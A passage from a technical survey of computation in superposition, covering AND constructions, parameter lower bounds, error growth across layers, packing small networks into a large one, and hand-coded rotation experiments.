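They state that the width only needs to grow in proportion to n/ε², up to logarithmic factors, but the construction they sketch requires more neurons. When all but one of the n features are active, each neuron in the average outputs the number of other active features it reads, so the error is again about sp. Keeping the error below ε requires p to be about ε/s, so the width grows as (s/ε)ⁿ. With p = 0.05 and 100 shared neurons for every combination, pairs require 40,000 neurons, triples 800,000 and sets of four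 16 million. The width is still polylogarithmic in m for any fixed n, but the construction quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

The essay has another method for triples, which uses the neurons for pairs with their bias of −1. Let A₁₂ be the average output of the neurons that read features 1 and 2, and A₁₂₃ the average for those that read all three. Then, up to interference,

1 AND 2 AND 3 = A₁₂ + A₁₃ + A₂₃ − A₁₂₃.

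If all three features are active, this is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. If only features 1 and 2 are active, it is 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0. The same neurons can be used for both pairs and triples, but enough of them still have to take all three features as input.

With ANDs of up to k features available, a single layer can represent every Boolean function of k features as a weighted sum. The catch is that the sum may contain up to 2^k terms, and their errors add up. The XOR of three features, which is 1 when an odd number of them are active, is

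x1 + x2 + x3 − 2(x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3) + 4x1x2x3.

The absolute values of the four ANDs' coefficients sum to 10, so an error of 0.1 in each AND could produce an error of 1 in the result. To compute a circuit with L successive steps of two-input logic in a single layer, Hänni and colleagues combine ANDs of up to 2^L features. The width of that layer grows exponentially with L, so deeper circuits need networks with more layers.

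The essay suggests that computing so many functions at once could be useful for attention in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Attention lets the model use information from earlier words when it processes the current one. The model compares a query vector from the current word with a key vector from each earlier word. It computes each key before it reaches the current word, so the key has to be useful for unpredictable queries.

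If the key contains the ANDs of many small sets of features, the query can act as a read-off vector for whichever condition matters at that moment. For example, it could pick out words with features 1 and 4 but not feature 9, because this condition equals (1 AND 4) − (1 AND 4 AND 9). The essay presents this as speculation about real transformers and does not test it.

### Limits of the model

All these results describe what happens as networks become very large. According to the essay, if real networks do something similar, their version will probably be "importantly different" to keep errors low at realistic sizes.

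The construction also relies on features being 0 or 1. Two features with value 0.5 add up to 1, so a neuron with a bias of −1 outputs nothing, just as it does when only one feature is fully present. Hänni and colleagues consider it plausible that features with more than two values, or with continuous ones, are common in real networks. A dense feature, active on a large share of inputs, is a problem for the averages because it adds the same interference on most inputs and counts toward the limit of s active features each time. Hänni and colleagues also acknowledge that their whole way of looking at neural computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

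## Lower bounds on neurons and parameters

A construction shows that some number of neurons is enough for a task, but a better construction might need far fewer. Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bounds on the number needed, in work released in 2024 and presented at ICLR in 2026. In their main task, the network must compute the AND of each pair in an arbitrary list of m′ pairs of features. They show that the weights must contain at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits of information. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the weight matrices are square, the network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons.

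### Counting the functions

The argument is easiest to follow for a task that reorders features without computing any logic on them. A network receives m′ features and must output them in an order that we choose in advance and build into the weights. Three features have six possible orders. Each order needs its own setting of the weights, because the same weights always give the same outputs. Two bits allow only four settings, so the network needs at least three bits.

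In general there are m′! orders (m′ × (m′ − 1) × … × 1), and B bits have 2^B settings. The network therefore needs

B ≥ log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ log₂ m′ − 1.44m′.

For one million features, this is about 18.5 million bits.

If descriptions can vary in length, a few orderings of the features may have very short ones. For example, leaving every feature in its place takes almost no description. Adler and Shavit therefore state the bound for almost all functions in the class. Even for these functions, a description may be a few bits shorter than the bound, but fewer than one function in 1,000 can have a description more than 10 bits shorter.

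To extend the argument to ANDs, Adler and Shavit fix a list of m′ pairs of features and consider every way of assigning the pairs to outputs numbered 1 to m′. They allow only inputs whose active features are exactly the two in a listed pair. Each of these m′ inputs turns on one output, and changing the assignment permutes the outputs, so there are again m′! functions to tell apart.

The bound therefore comes mainly from the need to send each result to the right place, rather than from computing the AND. A permutation is linear, so it needs a ReLU only to suppress interference.

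Adler and Shavit prove a weaker bound, on the order of m′ bits, for the case where the order of the outputs doesn't matter. In that proof, the network has to compute the right m′ ANDs out of only 2m′ candidates. With more candidates, specifying which pairs to compute can take more bits. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and an error-free network that can compute the ANDs of any million of those pairs needs about 20.4 million bits, even if the outputs may come in any order.

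### Allowing errors

Real networks make mistakes, and a network that may be wrong on some inputs could use the same weights for two functions that rarely differ. If the network may err on up to a share δ of the inputs, with δ below one half, Adler and Shavit select a subset of the functions in which any two differ on more than a share 2δ of the inputs. The network's outputs are then always closer to the intended function than to any other in the subset, so the weights still determine which function was intended, just as an error-correcting code allows a garbled message to be recovered.

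We can build a large subset of this kind by keeping any order of the outputs, discarding all others that differ from it in at most 2δm′ places, and repeating with the rest. Each round removes at most m′!/((1 − 2δ)m′)! of the m′! orders from the pool, so the subset contains at least ((1 − 2δ)m′)! orders. For a million outputs, a network needs at least 14.5 million bits if it may be wrong on 10% of inputs, and at least 3.2 million if it may be wrong on 40%.

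These percentages cover only inputs that should turn on an output. If we counted all pairs of a million features equally, only about two inputs in a million would turn on any of the million ANDs. A network that always output zero would be right 99.9998% of the time and would need no information about the list.

How errors are counted also matters when a single input can produce many of them. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a single layer of threshold neurons with random feature directions and random sparse inputs. It finds that making the expected number of wrong outputs vanish can take more dimensions than making every output correct with high probability. Errors tend to occur together because the outputs share neurons. If 5,000 outputs fail together on one input in 1,000 and otherwise all are correct, every output is correct 99.9% of the time, yet the average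 number of errors per input is five.

### From bits to neurons

The bound on bits applies to any architecture and any activation function, because the proof assumes only that the weights determine what the network computes. To bound the number of neurons, Adler and Shavit also assume square weight matrices, so that a layer of d neurons has d² weights, and a constant number of bits per weight. At one bit per weight, 18.5 million bits fill a single matrix 4,300 neurons wide. At 16 bits per weight, a width of about 1,075 is enough. Spreading the same information over 100 matrices would reduce the width by a further factor of ten.

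The counting argument gives a much weaker bound if the precision of the weights is unlimited. *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026) examines a neuron that outputs whether a weighted sum of n binary inputs exceeds a threshold. Muroga's lower bound implies that such a neuron can compute at least 2^(0.33n²) different functions. With 1,000 inputs, this is about 330 bits per weight. A layer of d such neurons could hold on the order of d³ bits, so the argument would require only a few hundred neurons for a million outputs. Practical networks use far fewer bits per weight, so assuming a constant number is reasonable for them.

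### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to their bound. It computes any chosen list of m′ ANDs with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and m′ log² m′ parameters. With base-2 logarithms and all unknown constants set to 1, the figures for one million ANDs are:

| | Neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 4,500 | 20 million |
| Construction | 20,000 | 400 million |

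The remaining gap is a factor of √log m′ (about 4.5 here) in neurons and log m′ (about 20) in parameters. Computing each AND with its own neuron would take a million neurons.

Each feature has a codeword of about log m′ randomly chosen neurons, or about 20 for a million features. An active feature sets its neurons to 1, and averaging those neurons recovers the feature. Each AND on the list also gets a random codeword, like the small sets of neurons that Hänni and colleagues assign to chosen pairs. The first weight matrix reads the two input features and sends both to the neurons in their AND's codeword, which each have a bias of −1, as in the universal AND layer. A second matrix reads the results and writes them into new codewords for the next layer.

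A network can read a million features separately from one set of codewords and write them to another without needing a million neurons to hold the readings. Reading and writing are both weighted sums, so we can multiply their matrices in advance to get a single d × d matrix.

Interference determines the width. Suppose the task is a permutation and one feature is active. Its codeword overlaps slightly with others, so the reading of each inactive feature has an average error of about log m′/d. Each neuron belongs to about m′ log m′/d codewords and collects the errors from all of them, for a total of

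m′ log² m′/d².

Two further ReLU steps can remove this error if it is below 1/4. They compute y = ReLU(x − 1/4) and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y), which turns any value up to 1/4 into 0 and any value of 3/4 or more into 1. To keep the average error below 1/4, d must be at least 2√m′ log m′, which is about 40,000 neurons for a million features, before allowing for random variation. Setting the constants to 1 therefore understates the number of neurons the construction needs.

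This scheme fails when a feature belongs to too many ANDs. A feature's influence, as Adler and Shavit define it, is the number of outputs it can affect. A feature with influence t connects to about t log m′ neurons, and two such features overlap by chance on about (t log m′)²/d of them. When t reaches m′^(1/4), about 32 for a million outputs, the accidental overlap is as large as a codeword. For features above this limit, the network assigns one random set of neurons to each feature, as in the universal AND layer. This works because a list of a million pairs can contain at most about 63,000 such features.

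When a pair combines a high-influence feature with a low-influence one, the network connects the low-influence feature only to neurons that its partners use. Two features that each appear in more than √m′ outputs would together activate a large share of the neurons. An extra neuron therefore detects when two such features are active and switches off that part of the network, while another part computes their AND.

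The finished network makes no errors on inputs with at most two active features. A random choice of codewords can fail, but the builder can test every pair and draw new codewords if any pair fails. Allowing up to s active features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor that grows exponentially with s, so the savings disappear once s exceeds some multiple of log m′.

Some limit on the number of active features seems unavoidable. Adler and Shavit point out that if a single layer could compute chosen ANDs on arbitrary inputs with somewhat fewer than m′/log m′ neurons, it would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. This widely used assumption is that finding two perpendicular vectors in a large set of binary vectors takes nearly as long as checking every pair. Sparse inputs can also produce dense outputs, because a single active feature can turn on a large share of a list of ORs. Adler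 and Shavit show that superposition cannot help with ORs when the maximum influence is high enough.

### Why universal AND can use fewer neurons

The universal AND layer appears to beat the lower bound. With a million features, it computes 500 billion ANDs. For that many ANDs, √(m′ log m′) is about 4.4 million neurons, but the earlier calculation for inputs with at most three active features gives only about 200,000.

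Because universal AND is a single fixed task, the counting argument gives a minimum of log₂(1) = 0 bits. A few lines of code could generate the layer's random connections. In an earlier version of their paper, Adler and Shavit state that the bound does not cover a network designed for one function, which would need no parameters in their model.

They give another reason in discussing the online essay by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni. In the essay's universal AND layer, only the neurons are in superposition, while every input and output feature has its own place. This helps to explain how the layer could handle even a variable task. To get the ANDs in a particular order, we could rearrange the read-off vectors without changing the neurons. The read-off weights would then encode the order, but they do not count towards the layer's width. In Adler and Shavit's model, each result must reach the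 next layer in a given codeword, so the network's own square matrices have to route it.

However, this second reason cannot be the whole explanation. In the random layers that Hänni and colleagues analyse, both the inputs and the ANDs are in superposition. With d³ input features, such a layer of d neurons would represent about d⁶/2 ANDs, far more than the roughly d²/log d that Adler and Shavit's bound allows. The layer can do this because its random weights, rather than a designer, determine which ANDs it computes and where each result appears.

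Shi and colleagues note that the difference between approximate and exact readings does not by itself explain the gaps between published bounds. The required width also depends on how the inputs are encoded, how sparse they are, and whether later layers must use the results.

### Storage compared with computation

The number of features that d neurons can store grows exponentially with d, but Adler and Shavit's limit on the number of chosen functions they can compute is on the order of d²/log d. The gap is so wide because activations only have to indicate which features are present in the current input, while the weights have to specify what the network does on every input. Naming two active features out of a million takes 39 bits, whereas specifying a million outputs in a chosen order takes 18.5 million bits.

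Difficulty in reading stored features cannot explain the gap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the directions used to write features from the probe vectors used to read them, and finds that with reasonable sparsity, a layer can store exponentially many features that later layers can easily access. But a layer that passes all its features on unchanged computes one fixed function, so its parameters don't have to specify which function it is. If the layer had to output the features in an arbitrary order, its parameters would again need m′ log m′ bits to specify that order, even though the layer computed nothing new.

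*Compressed Computation* infers from this gap that models are very likely to run short of computing capacity before storage. This is plausible if a model needs a large, irregular collection of functions. The inference is weaker if many of the functions follow a common rule, as in universal AND, because the weights then have much less to specify.

### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes weights from a network, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Adler and Shavit conclude that there is an explicit limit on how much either can shrink a model while preserving its expressibility, the range of functions it can compute with different weights. They apply the same reasoning to quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

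The limit applies to the total information needed to describe the network, which the number of nonzero weights can understate. A network with one neuron for each of a million ANDs needs only two million nonzero input weights, far fewer than the construction's 400 million. But if there are a million input features, recording which feature each weight comes from takes about 20 bits per weight, or 40 million bits in total. That is only slightly more than the 39 million bits needed to specify an arbitrary ordered list of a million such pairs. Superposition therefore reduces the number of neurons needed for this task, but it reduces the information needed to describe the network by almost nothing.

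The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the compressed network must be able to compute any function in the class. Someone who compresses a trained model wants to preserve one particular function, and how small the network can be depends on that function's regularities. Adler and Shavit acknowledge in the earlier version that a given language model could, in theory, have an equivalent with no parameters. They reply that in practice people start with a general architecture and let training select the function. This is a good reason to expect limits on the architecture before training, but it does not show how much of a trained model is redundant.

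To extend the bound to language models, the earlier version proposes a thought experiment in which the same architecture is trained separately on many different shuffles of a training set of r tokens (words or pieces of words). If sufficiently different shuffles always led to significantly different models, the weights would need on the order of r log r bits. Adler and Shavit conjecture that the models would always differ in this way, but do not prove it. Their own counting argument shows that the conjecture fails for many models. A trillion tokens have about 2^(38 trillion) orders, while a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters has only 2^(1.6 trillion) possible settings, so a vast number of shuffles would have to produce identical models.

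Adler and Shavit also conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of how many features a network computes. By their bound, one billion 16-bit parameters can specify at most about 580 million ANDs in an arbitrary order, and their construction shows that a network can come within logarithmic factors of such a limit. But the parameter count is a good estimate of what a trained model computes only if training uses most of that capacity, and uses it on functions about as irregular as an arbitrary list. The proofs do not address either condition.

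## Errors across many layers, and small networks packed into a large one

In a network with several layers, each layer passes its errors to the next along with its results. The error bound for an AND doubles at every step, so after ten steps an initial error of 0.01 could reach about 10. Interference from features not used in the calculation can grow even faster.

Suppose 10,000 features have random directions in a layer of 1,000 dimensions, and the next layer's weights have to move each feature to a new random direction. The weights read every feature and write its value along the new direction. If only one feature is active, with value 1, the other 9,999 should read 0 but typically read about 0.03 or −0.03, and the weights write these values too. In the next layer, these small errors add up to a typical error of 0.1 in the reading of every feature. The error is 0.3 one layer later and 1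 the layer after that, as large as the active feature. In general, with m features in d dimensions, each layer multiplies the error by about √(m/d), which exceeds 1 whenever there are more features than dimensions.

Sparsity does not prevent this growth in error. An inactive feature adds nothing to the activation vector, but its weights remain in the network and pass on any noise that reaches them. A layer that kept every feature in place could avoid the problem because it would multiply the error by exactly 1. But a network that computes different things with different features has to handle them separately, so it needs some way to remove noise between steps.

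### Error correction for Boolean features

If every feature is 0 or 1, a layer can round the readings, as Adler and Shavit's network does. Hänni and colleagues do this with a step made of two ReLUs:

3ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3ReLU(x − 2/3).

The step is 0 for any x up to 1/3 and 1 for any x from 2/3 upwards. Four such steps, which take eight ReLUs, form a staircase that rounds any value within 1/3 of a whole number between −2 and 2 to that number. (Estimates of the network's width ignore this factor of eight.)

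The layer has too few neurons to round each feature separately, so it rounds sums of features. Each feature gets a new random codeword of about √(d/s) neurons, each with a random sign. The weights take each feature's value from the previous layer and add it, with the assigned sign, to every neuron in the feature's codeword. Few features are active and their codewords rarely overlap, so almost every neuron should receive −1, 0 or 1. Rounding restores these values, and the signed average over a codeword then recovers the feature.

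Whether rounding works depends on how many features each neuron reads. With a million neurons and four active features, each codeword has 500 neurons and each reading from the previous layer is off by about 0.002. If there are 10 million features, each neuron reads about 5,000 of them, and the errors typically add up to about √5,000 × 0.002, or 0.14. The total error is within the tolerance of 1/3 for 98% of neurons, and averaging over 500 neurons makes the remaining mistakes harmless. With a billion features, the typical error would be 1.4, which is too large for rounding to be useful.

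Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is about d^1.5 features, the same as for the sparse AND layer. In the example, d^1.5 is a billion, so the ignored factors make a large difference even with a million neurons.

The exponent of 1.5 comes from the length of the codewords. If each codeword has c neurons, each neuron reads about mc/d features, with an error of about 1/√d in each. The total noise is √(mc)/d, which stays small only if m is below about d²/c. Codewords of √d neurons give d^1.5, while the much shorter codewords of Adler and Shavit allow nearly d². But long codewords keep even the largest errors small, because a single shared neuron changes a reading by only 1/c.

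The resulting lemma is that one layer can return the same Boolean features with less interference if m is at most about d^1.5 and the incoming interference is at most about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. A more detailed version in the appendix bounds the outgoing error by about log d × √(s/d) for any incoming error below the rounding threshold. Once the neurons hold whole numbers again, the only remaining error comes from overlaps between the new codewords, so errors from earlier layers do not accumulate.

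Hänni and colleagues use the lemma to emulate a Boolean circuit that has m features at each of L stages and computes each new feature from at most two old ones. Their network has 2L layers, alternating between layers that compute ANDs and layers that correct errors, and L can be as large as any fixed power of m. Its width is about m^(2/3)s², ignoring logarithmic factors, where s is the number of active features. Giving every feature its own neuron would take a width of m. Because of the factor s², a network with ten active features is narrower than that only if m is more than a million.

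The theorem covers only inputs that activate at most s features at every stage of the circuit. An input with three active features does not qualify if those three turn on thousands of others at the next stage. The network may fail on a fraction of the qualifying inputs, but this fraction shrinks faster than any power of 1/m. Failures come from unlucky overlaps, such as when three active features share a neuron and have the same sign there, so the neuron should hold 3 but the staircase stops at 2. When s is fixed, some choice of weights works for every qualifying input, as with the single AND layer.

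If trained networks correct errors like this, changes to their activations should barely affect the output until the changes reach some threshold. Hänni and colleagues cite, as weak evidence for this, an experiment by Heimersheim and Mendel that found such plateaus in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI.

Rounding also works only if the allowed values are known in advance. A feature with value 0.5 is on the steep part of the staircase, where the slope of 3 triples any error, so calculations with continuous values need another method.

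### Packing small networks into a large one

*Circuits in Superposition* (Apollo Research, 2024) proposes a more general approach, which packs T small neural networks, each performing an arbitrary task, into one large network. The large network has too few neurons for each small network to have its own, but only z of the T small networks are active on any given input.

These are residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, instead of replacing it. Each small network gets a random subspace of the large network's residual stream. Each neuron in a small network corresponds to a random set of neurons in the large one, and the size of the set is roughly the logarithm of the layer's width. The next set of weights recovers the small neuron's value by averaging over that set.

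The small networks interfere with each other in two ways. Their subspaces overlap slightly, so an inactive network receives a small input when it should receive zero. They also share neurons in the large network, so a neuron can respond to the wrong small network. Averaging solves the second problem, as in the universal AND layer, but the overlap between subspaces limits how many small networks fit. If each small network has n parameters, the large one needs about zTn parameters, ignoring logarithms.

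The number of small networks that fit therefore depends on how many weights the large network has, whereas without superposition it would depend on the number of neurons. Doubling the width of every layer gives twice as many neurons but four times as many weights, so about four times as many small networks fit.

However, the calculation was wrong for networks with more than one layer. The formula for a layer's input included the noise inherited from the previous layer, but the error estimates covered only the new interference each layer adds. A researcher commented that they got the same result for one layer, but that the noise grew too much from layer to layer. Every small network writes its output back to the residual stream, even the inactive ones, whose outputs are just noise. In August 2025, Apollo Research added a notice that some of the mathematics was wrong and linked to a corrected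 version. According to the notice, the main conclusions change little.

### The corrected construction

The corrected version drops the residual stream and packs T ordinary networks, each with w neurons per layer, into a network with d neurons per layer. All of them have the same number of layers. The construction assumes that:

- at most z of the small networks are active on any input, where z is far below d/w
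- every neuron of an inactive network has the value 0
- a little noise in an inactive network does not make any of its neurons respond in the next layer
- the weights of different small networks are uncorrelated, so their errors mostly cancel.

The third assumption is essential, but a small network that lacks this robustness can gain it from two extra neurons per layer. The middle two assumptions can hold together only if the small networks have negative biases, which the equations leave out. Each large neuron serves many small ones, so their biases could add up and suppress a neuron that an active network needs. The researchers who made the correction acknowledge the omission and say that a more detailed construction can handle the biases without changing the general result.

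We divide the large network's d neurons into w blocks. The first neuron of every small network goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on. Neurons from the same small network are often active together, but they never share a neuron of the large network because they are in different blocks.

Each small neuron has r copies within its block, each on a different large neuron. Any two small neurons may share at most one large neuron. If r is 5, an active network can disturb at most one of the five copies of another network's neuron, which changes the average of the copies by at most a fifth of the active neuron's value.

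One way to satisfy this rule is to space each network's copies evenly and use different spacings for different networks. For example, copies at positions 0, 1 and 2 share only position 0 with copies at 0, 5 and 10. The general method uses prime factors to choose spacings so that no two networks share more than one position.

The large network's weights from one layer to the next are

W = Σₜ EₜBₜRₜ.

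For each small network t, Rₜ averages the copies of its neurons in the previous layer, Bₜ applies the network's own w × w weight matrix, and Eₜ sends each result to the r copies of the corresponding neuron in the next layer. Summing EₜBₜRₜ over all T networks gives a single d × d matrix. Without interference, all copies of a neuron would have the same value, and their average would equal that value.

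The assignment of networks to neurons has to change at random from layer to layer. Otherwise, an inactive network that picked up noise from an active neighbour would pass it back to that neighbour in the next layer. The researchers noticed this only when they wrote code for the construction.

### How errors arise and spread

Even correct activity in one small network disturbs the others, because they share neurons. The researchers call this the embedding overlap error. Suppose one network is active and we read a neuron of an inactive one. The chance that it shares a large neuron with the corresponding neuron of the active network is about r²w/d. If it does, the reading is off by 1/r of the active neuron's value. For values of about 1, the average squared error is

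(r²w/d) × (1/r²) = w/d.

The typical error is therefore √(w/d), or √(zw/d) if z networks are active, regardless of the number of copies. The worst-case error does depend on the number of copies. If the inactive network shares a neuron with all z active ones, the error can be z/r, so r has to be much larger than z.

The propagation error comes from noise in the previous layer. An active network shares neurons with many inactive ones, and the weights of those inactive networks pass on whatever noise they read. Each of the T networks passes on a fraction √(w/d) of its own noise, which is about √(zw/d). Since these contributions are uncorrelated, the total is

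√(Tw/d) × √(zw/d) = (w/d)√(zT).

Noise can also wrongly turn a ReLU on or off. This ReLU activation error adds almost nothing, because it occurs only when the noise is larger than the value it overrides, and the other two estimates already include noise of that size.

The propagation error first appears in layer 2. We can choose how to place the inputs, so we can give each small network's first layer exactly the values it needs, without reading them from neurons shared with other networks. After layer 1, however, the inactive networks contain a little overlap error, which the weights into layer 2 pass on to the active ones. Every later layer also computes from results that are already in superposition.

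If noise could also pass freely between inactive networks, each layer would multiply it by about √(Tw/d). This factor exceeds 1 whenever the small networks have more neurons in total than the large one, which is the only case where packing them is useful. The construction prevents this growth by keeping a neuron in the large network at 0 if it serves only inactive networks. Each of those networks gives the neuron an input that is zero or negative despite the noise, so the sum is too, and the ReLU outputs 0. Noise can then pass only through the neurons that active networks use, which are a small part of the layer.

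The table shows the difference for 1,000 small networks of width 10 in a large network of width 1,000, with one small network active and typical neuron values of about 1. The last column shows what would happen if noise could pass through every neuron.

| Layer | Noise in inactive networks | Noise in the active network | Noise without suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
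| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3,000 |

The noise in inactive networks stays at 0.1 because the ReLUs clear it at every layer. The noise in active networks grows, but only as the square root of the number of layers. By layer 10 it is nearly as large as the signal, so a network this deep could not reliably run 1,000 small networks unless the small networks also corrected errors in their own active values.

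### How many small networks fit

The propagation error has to be smaller than the signal. Setting (w/d)√(zT) to 1 gives a limit of about

T = d²/(zw²)

for typical errors. To keep every error small on every possible input, the limit has to be lower. There are about T^z combinations of z active networks, and the largest of n random errors is about √(2 log n) times their typical size. The number of combinations therefore adds a factor of about z log T to the squared error, and the limit becomes, up to constants and logarithms,

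T = d²/(z²w²).

With d = 1,000, w = 10 and z = 1, the limit is 1,000²/10², or 10,000 small networks. Together they have 100,000 neurons per layer, a hundred times as many as the large network. But each has only 100 weights per layer, so together they have one million, the same number as the large network. If two small networks can be active at once, the limit falls to 2,500, and together they have a quarter as many weights as the large network.

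This agrees with the lower bounds on parameters. Apollo Research states as a general principle that a network cannot implement more distinct operations than it has parameters. The original version's error estimate for a single layer also leads to d²/(zw²), up to logarithmic factors, so the correction did not change the main conclusion.

The figure of 10,000 is far from achievable in practice, because the typical error in layer 2 is then already as large as the signal. Reducing the error to 0.1 requires cutting T by a factor of 100, to 100 small networks. But a large network of width 1,000 can hold 100 networks of width 10 without any sharing or error. At this size, the construction has an advantage only if the small networks tolerate larger errors.

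The rule against sharing more than one neuron also limits how many networks fit. The 100 neurons in each block form 4,950 pairs. A small neuron with r copies occupies r(r − 1)/2 of those pairs, and no other network may use the same pair. With two copies, at most 4,950 networks fit, and with six copies, at most 330. So 10,000 networks cannot fit with more than one copy of each neuron. Since r has to grow with z to limit the worst overlaps, this rule alone gives a limit proportional to d²/(z²w²).

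This constrains experiments in practice. *Rotations in Superposition* describes hand-coded networks of this kind, and a researcher commenting on it explains that they used six copies because more would have broken the rule at that size.

The advantage appears in wider networks. With d = 100,000, about a million of the same small networks fit with a typical error of 0.1 in layer 2, compared with 10,000 if none share neurons. The large network also has room for up to ten copies of each neuron.

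A wide layer can store the activations of far more small networks than it can run. The researchers estimate that a layer can store about e^(d/8zw)/w sets of w values if it does not have to compute with them. For a width of 1,000, that is about 27,000 sets, compared with the 10,000 networks that the capacity formula allows. For a width of 10,000, it is about 10^53 sets, compared with one million networks.

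### From separate networks to circuits

The small networks described so far are independent of each other, but Apollo Research notes that later ones could take the outputs of earlier ones as inputs. In the vision network InceptionV1, for example, a detector for dogs facing either way combines a detector for dogs facing left with one for dogs facing right. The three detectors are active on different sets of inputs, so it makes sense to treat them as separate small networks connected in a circuit.

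The corrected calculation does not fully cover this case, because it assumes that the small networks' activity and weights are uncorrelated, while connected networks are often active together. The researchers also say that the comparison of parameter counts may not carry over directly, because specifying the circuit includes specifying how its parts connect. Small networks that do similar things could share some machinery, but their errors might then add up instead of cancelling.

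If real networks resemble this construction, the basic unit of computation need not be a feature with a single direction. A small network can occupy a subspace of several dimensions and use any representation there, including a dense or nonlinear one. It can also spread its steps over more layers than necessary, so a single layer of the large network might contain many unfinished calculations that make little sense by themselves.

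The weights could be easier to interpret than the activations. In the construction, the large network's weights are a sum of contributions, one from each small network, so decomposing the weights might recover the small networks. Apollo Research was trying this in 2024. It also warned that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in a way that would lead training to produce such circuits.

### What experiments with one layer can miss

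The researchers who made the correction point out that the propagation error doesn't arise in a toy network with only one layer of computation, so training doesn't push the network to suppress that error. Its solution could be useless in a deeper network. They suggest either training networks with more layers or adding noise to the inputs to imitate what a later layer would receive.

They expect noise to change how circuits connect to neurons. A neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through, so a circuit that uses most of the layer will collect noise from most of the other circuits. They therefore tentatively predict that circuits in deep networks use only small fractions of the available neurons.

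In GPT-2, about 20% of the neurons in these layers are active at a time, far more than in the construction. But a pair of active neurons can also suppress noise. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0 and above 1, so small changes to x within either range don't change its output, even though both neurons are active when x is above 1.

One of the researchers tested the prediction in a preliminary experiment. In toy networks with one layer and clean inputs, training produced circuits that connected to many neurons. When she added noise to the inputs, the circuits connected to few neurons. *Compressed Computation* found dense circuits in its toy model of universal AND, which is consistent with the result for clean inputs.

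She acknowledges that the experiment is weak evidence and describes the work as unfinished. She trained the networks to minimise squared error, which does little to discourage two circuits from using exactly the same neurons. The experiment also does not rule out other ways of suppressing noise. The researchers have not investigated whether transformer operations such as layer normalisation, which rescales activations, could help.

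The argument against one-layer experiments also depends on where the inputs come from. Layer 1 avoids the propagation error only because the network's designer, or training, can choose how to place the inputs. If an experiment fixes the inputs in superposition, even a single layer has to read features that interfere with one another, as Hänni and colleagues' sparse AND layer does. Such an experiment can reveal part of the problem, but with only one layer it cannot show whether the errors in the outputs are small enough for a next layer to use them.

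## Hand-coded networks that test the many-layer constructions

Researchers can write a network's weights by hand to test a many-layer construction without relying on training to find it. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) gives the corrected method for packing small networks into a large one. Linsefors also coded a small example to check the mathematics, and found that the method's vague assumptions about the small networks mattered in practice. *Rotations in Superposition* reports the full experiment, in which errors grew much faster than predicted. Alex Gibson then designed a network with no errors, although it can run only one small network at a time.

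### Rotations that can be switched off

In the experiment, each small network receives a point in the plane and rotates it about the origin five times, once per layer, by an angle chosen randomly for that network. The researchers wanted a simple task, but plain rotations would not work because an inactive network has to output 0 even if a little noise reaches it. A rotation preserves a vector's length, so the noise would pass through without shrinking.

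They therefore made each rotation depend on an on-indicator, a value α that is 1 if the small network is active and 0 if it is not. If u is one coordinate of the rotated point, the network computes

ReLU(u + 2α − 1) − α.

When α is 1, this is ReLU(u + 1) − 1, which equals u because the point is never more than 1 from the origin. When α is 0, the result is 0 for any u up to 1, so the noise disappears.

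The on-indicator also has to survive five layers. The simplest update, ReLU(2α − 1), keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, but at every layer it doubles any error in the indicator of an active network. The researchers use two neurons instead:

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

This is 0 for any α up to 0.25 and 1 for any α of 0.75 or more, so each layer removes errors smaller than 0.25. (The researchers print the two terms in the opposite order, which would give −1 for an active network, but the weights they list match the order here.) Each small network therefore has four neurons per layer, two for the on-indicator and two for the coordinates.

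### Changes to the theory

These small networks have biases, which the earlier calculation left out. The new construction gives every large neuron in a block the same bias, so the small networks must all have the same biases in each layer. If their biases differ but have the same sign, rescaling the networks can make the biases match. If the signs differ, the small networks may need up to twice as many neurons.

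The earlier calculation also assumed that the weights of different small networks were uncorrelated. Here the on-indicator weights are identical in every small network, so noise passing through them would add up instead of cancelling. The researchers therefore split each small network's weights into the average across all small networks and its deviation from that average. They embed the deviations as before and use a separate matrix for the average. This matrix has positive weights between neurons in the large network that some small network connects, and negative weights between the rest. They choose the negative weights so that the interference between different small networks is zero on average.

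They also added the assumption that an active network does not magnify its own errors from layer to layer, and acknowledged that the earlier construction had needed it too. Rotations meet this condition because they preserve lengths.

### Predicted and measured errors

The main test packed 557 small networks into a large one with 1,000 neurons per layer, using six copies of each small neuron. Only 250 would fit if they didn't share neurons. The table compares the results with always guessing zero, which gives an error of 1 because the correct output of an active network always has length 1. The predictions come from the researchers' formula.

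| Small networks active | Predicted mean squared error after five rotations | Rotations for which the average error beats guessing | Rotations for which every network beats guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 3 | 0 |

With one network active, the predicted mean squared error after l rotations is roughly (l − 1)T(w/d)², so it should grow by the same small amount at each layer. The predictions were good for the first layer but increasingly too low after that. By the fifth rotation, the measured error was at least 30 times the prediction. The researchers had guessed part of the formula for several active networks instead of deriving it, and found deviations of up to 50% when they checked that part. This cannot explain the gap, because the deviations are too small and the guessed part is zero when only one network is active.

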